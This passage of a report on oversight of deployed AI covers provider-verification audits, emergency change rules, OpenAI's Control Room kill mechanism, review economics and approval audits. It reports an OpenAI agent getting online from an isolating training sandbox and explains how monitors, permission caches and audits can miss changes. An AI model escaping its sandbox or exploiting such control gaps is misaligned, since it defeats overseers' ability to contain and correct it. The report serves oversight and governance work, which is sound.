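Most customers can't make a provider supply attestations. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, found only one method that a customer could use alone to verify what a provider runs. The method compares the API's replies with those of a reference copy of the model. With about ten replies per prompt, it typically had a 77% chance of detecting a difference. If the model's weights are secret, the customer has no reference copy and can only compare the API's new replies with its earlier ones.

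*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a 200-request audit that costs less than 16 cents in API charges. When a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to a substitute model, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in up to 6.9% of audits of honest services, so a customer who ran it daily could get as many as 25 false alarms a year. The audit deliberately tolerates different default system prompts, because an honest provider may use them, so it would be unsuitable for detecting a prompt edit.

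Counting tokens can reveal a hidden prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of input tokens a provider reports with the number the customer sent. A persistent surplus means the provider has added text. The count doesn't show what that text says, and it wouldn't change if the provider replaced the text with other text of the same length.

Customers who buy from unofficial resellers may not even get the model they were sold. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that what one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of competition math problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

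Providers who cooperate can offer stronger evidence. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. The survey describes a system that does this for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof can take nearly 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks samples of the computation instead, which reduces the time from minutes to milliseconds. Its security argument depends on different models leaving distinguishable traces.

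*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to detect substitute models, cheaper system prompts and reduced thinking while keeping the prompt secret. If it works at scale, customers could detect an undisclosed change like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code's default thinking level. They would still have to decide whether the approved prompt was any good, and *AISPA* (2026) notes that there is no shared standard for judging whether system prompts serve users' interests.

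### Acting alone in an emergency

A strict deployment system would have blocked OpenAI's Sunday-night repair of ChatGPT's prompt until someone approved it. Companies therefore need an emergency route, but it should give an engineer only as much power as the emergency requires. The homework company might use these rules:

| Action | Who may act alone | How long it lasts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
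| Stop the assistant | Engineer on call or safety officer | Until the safety officer approves a restart | Review the next working day |
| Restore the last approved configuration | Engineer on call | No limit | Immediate notice to the safety officer |
| Release a new, unapproved edit | Engineer on call | Four hours | Immediate notice, full tests, then approval or replacement |
| Remove a safety instruction or filter | Nobody | Not applicable | The engineer and the safety officer or her deputy must agree |

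When the four hours run out, the software should alert the safety officer, who can approve the edit, choose an earlier configuration or stop the assistant. It should not restore the previous version automatically, because that version may have caused the emergency. If neither the officer nor her deputy answers, the assistant goes offline. A hospital might need a different fallback, because losing a tool in the middle of treatment can also do harm.

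The company should also decide beforehand what justifies stopping the system. The SEC thought Knight's technologists needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An engineer who has to decide alone whether to halt the whole business will be tempted to keep looking for the fault instead.

Emergency access can also become routine. If engineers use it for 3 edits in one month and 30 in the next, either the product has serious problems or ordinary review is too slow. Someone who didn't make the edits should review each one and report the monthly count to the chief executive.

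### Control Room and other controls that developers disclose

Stan reported in September that an OpenAI agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox meant to isolate it, and that the company took 2.5 hours to stop it (*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). On November 9, OpenAI announced a system for stopping such runs faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as central software that tracks the company's research workloads, including training, evaluation and data processing, and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

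Whenever a research job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if someone has revoked it. A revocation can take up to 35 seconds to work because of a cache of earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Monitoring models that inspect the reasoning and actions of models in training can also pause a job directly. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it works again.

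Deciding to stop a run may take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI stops a run if staff can't clear a monitoring alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Cutting the stopping time from 35 seconds to zero would therefore matter less than detecting problems sooner.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI says its public services have a more centralized design and their own way to withdraw a model. A prompt edit in ChatGPT would not go through Control Room, and permission to run a research job doesn't mean anyone has approved the job's prompt.

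Checking permission at every request is close to what a deployment system for approved configurations would do, though that system would need to check the configuration's string as well as the job's identity. The main drawback for a public product is that any fault in the control system would interrupt the service.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that the company uses more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights from theft. These controls include two-person authorization, stricter change management and software that lets computers run only approved programs. The same techniques could protect a system prompt, which is a much smaller file and can be stored without special hardware.

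### When review is worth the delay

Review holds up good edits along with bad ones. Let p be the share of edits that do harm, c the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful one, H the harm it does per hour, and T the number of hours it would otherwise stay live. On average, review prevents pcHT of harm per edit. If review delays every edit by D hours, and a good edit is worth B per hour, the delay costs (1 − p)BD. Ignoring reviewers' pay, review is worthwhile when:

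pcHT > (1 − p)BD

Suppose 2% of edits are harmful and review takes four hours. The table gives the ratio of H to B above which review is worthwhile.

| Situation | Chance of catching a harmful edit | Time live if missed | Break-even H/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review, slow detection | 50% | 96 hours | 4 |
| Hurried review, slow detection | 5% | 96 hours | 41 |
| Careful review, fast detection | 50% | 2 hours | 196 |

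In the first situation, review makes sense for an instruction about self-harm, because the hourly harm from losing it could easily be more than four times the hourly benefit of slightly faster replies. Review makes little sense for the wording of an error message. A hurried reviewer causes as much delay as a careful one, with a tenth of the benefit.

Fast detection and rollback can replace much of the review, but only for harm that the company can notice and reverse, such as a crash. For an emergency repair, B is large because the edit stops harm that is already happening, and waiting four hours could do more harm than a mistake in the edit.

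All these numbers are invented, and few companies are likely to know their own. A company could estimate c by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers catch, and p by carefully testing a random sample of past edits.

### Measuring the gap

An audit can measure how often the accountable person approves what customers use. The auditor should start from the live system, because a list of approvals leaves out every change that nobody approved. If each server has recorded its configuration string every few minutes, each new string marks a change.

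Suppose the homework company made 1,000 changes in a quarter. The auditor randomly samples each kind of change, taking a larger fraction of the rare kinds. A change counts as owner-approved only if the safety officer, or a deputy she had named, approved that exact version before release and did not write it.

| Kind of change | Made | Sampled | Owner-approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
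| Safety filter | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Prompt or setting | 350 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Harness code | 600 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Multiplying the owner-approved share of each type of change in the sample by the number of changes of that type gives 9 + 30 + 70 + 300 = 409 owner-approved changes out of 1,000, or about 41%, which leaves a gap of about 59%. The raw sample total, 59 out of 130 or 45%, overstates the owner-approved share because the sample contains too many model versions and filters.

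The separate rows are more useful than the total. A board that heard only about new models would think the safety officer approved 90% of changes, even though she approved only about one in five prompt edits. With a sample of 50, the true share of prompt edits she approved is probably between 10% and 33%, which is precise enough to show a problem.

The auditor then looks at why the other 40 prompt edits failed:

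- 16 had no approval at all, so the deployment system let through versions it should have rejected.
- 12 had approval from a colleague. The safety officer could formally delegate such edits to the colleague or start reviewing them herself.
- 8 had changed after she approved them, which a check of the string would have caught.
- 4 had approval only after release. The auditor checks whether they were real emergencies.

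Access lists show who could have changed a system without approval. Suppose 60 accounts can edit the live prompt, of which 45 belong to people and 15 to AI agents or other software. Seven of the people have changed jobs and no longer need access. Twelve of the accounts can release an edit without anyone else's approval. Even if every edit in the sample had been properly approved, any of those 12 could still change the prompt without approval, as someone did at xAI.

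The safety officer could raise the company's score without improving anything by approving every edit unread, so the auditor should also check how many planted faults she catches. The company should not aim for 100% in every row, because she would then spend most of her time on harness code that can't affect safety. For filters and safety instructions, however, any score below 100% needs an explanation.

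The large AI developers do not name an approver for prompt edits in their public frameworks, so an auditor would first have to ask who the accountable owner is.
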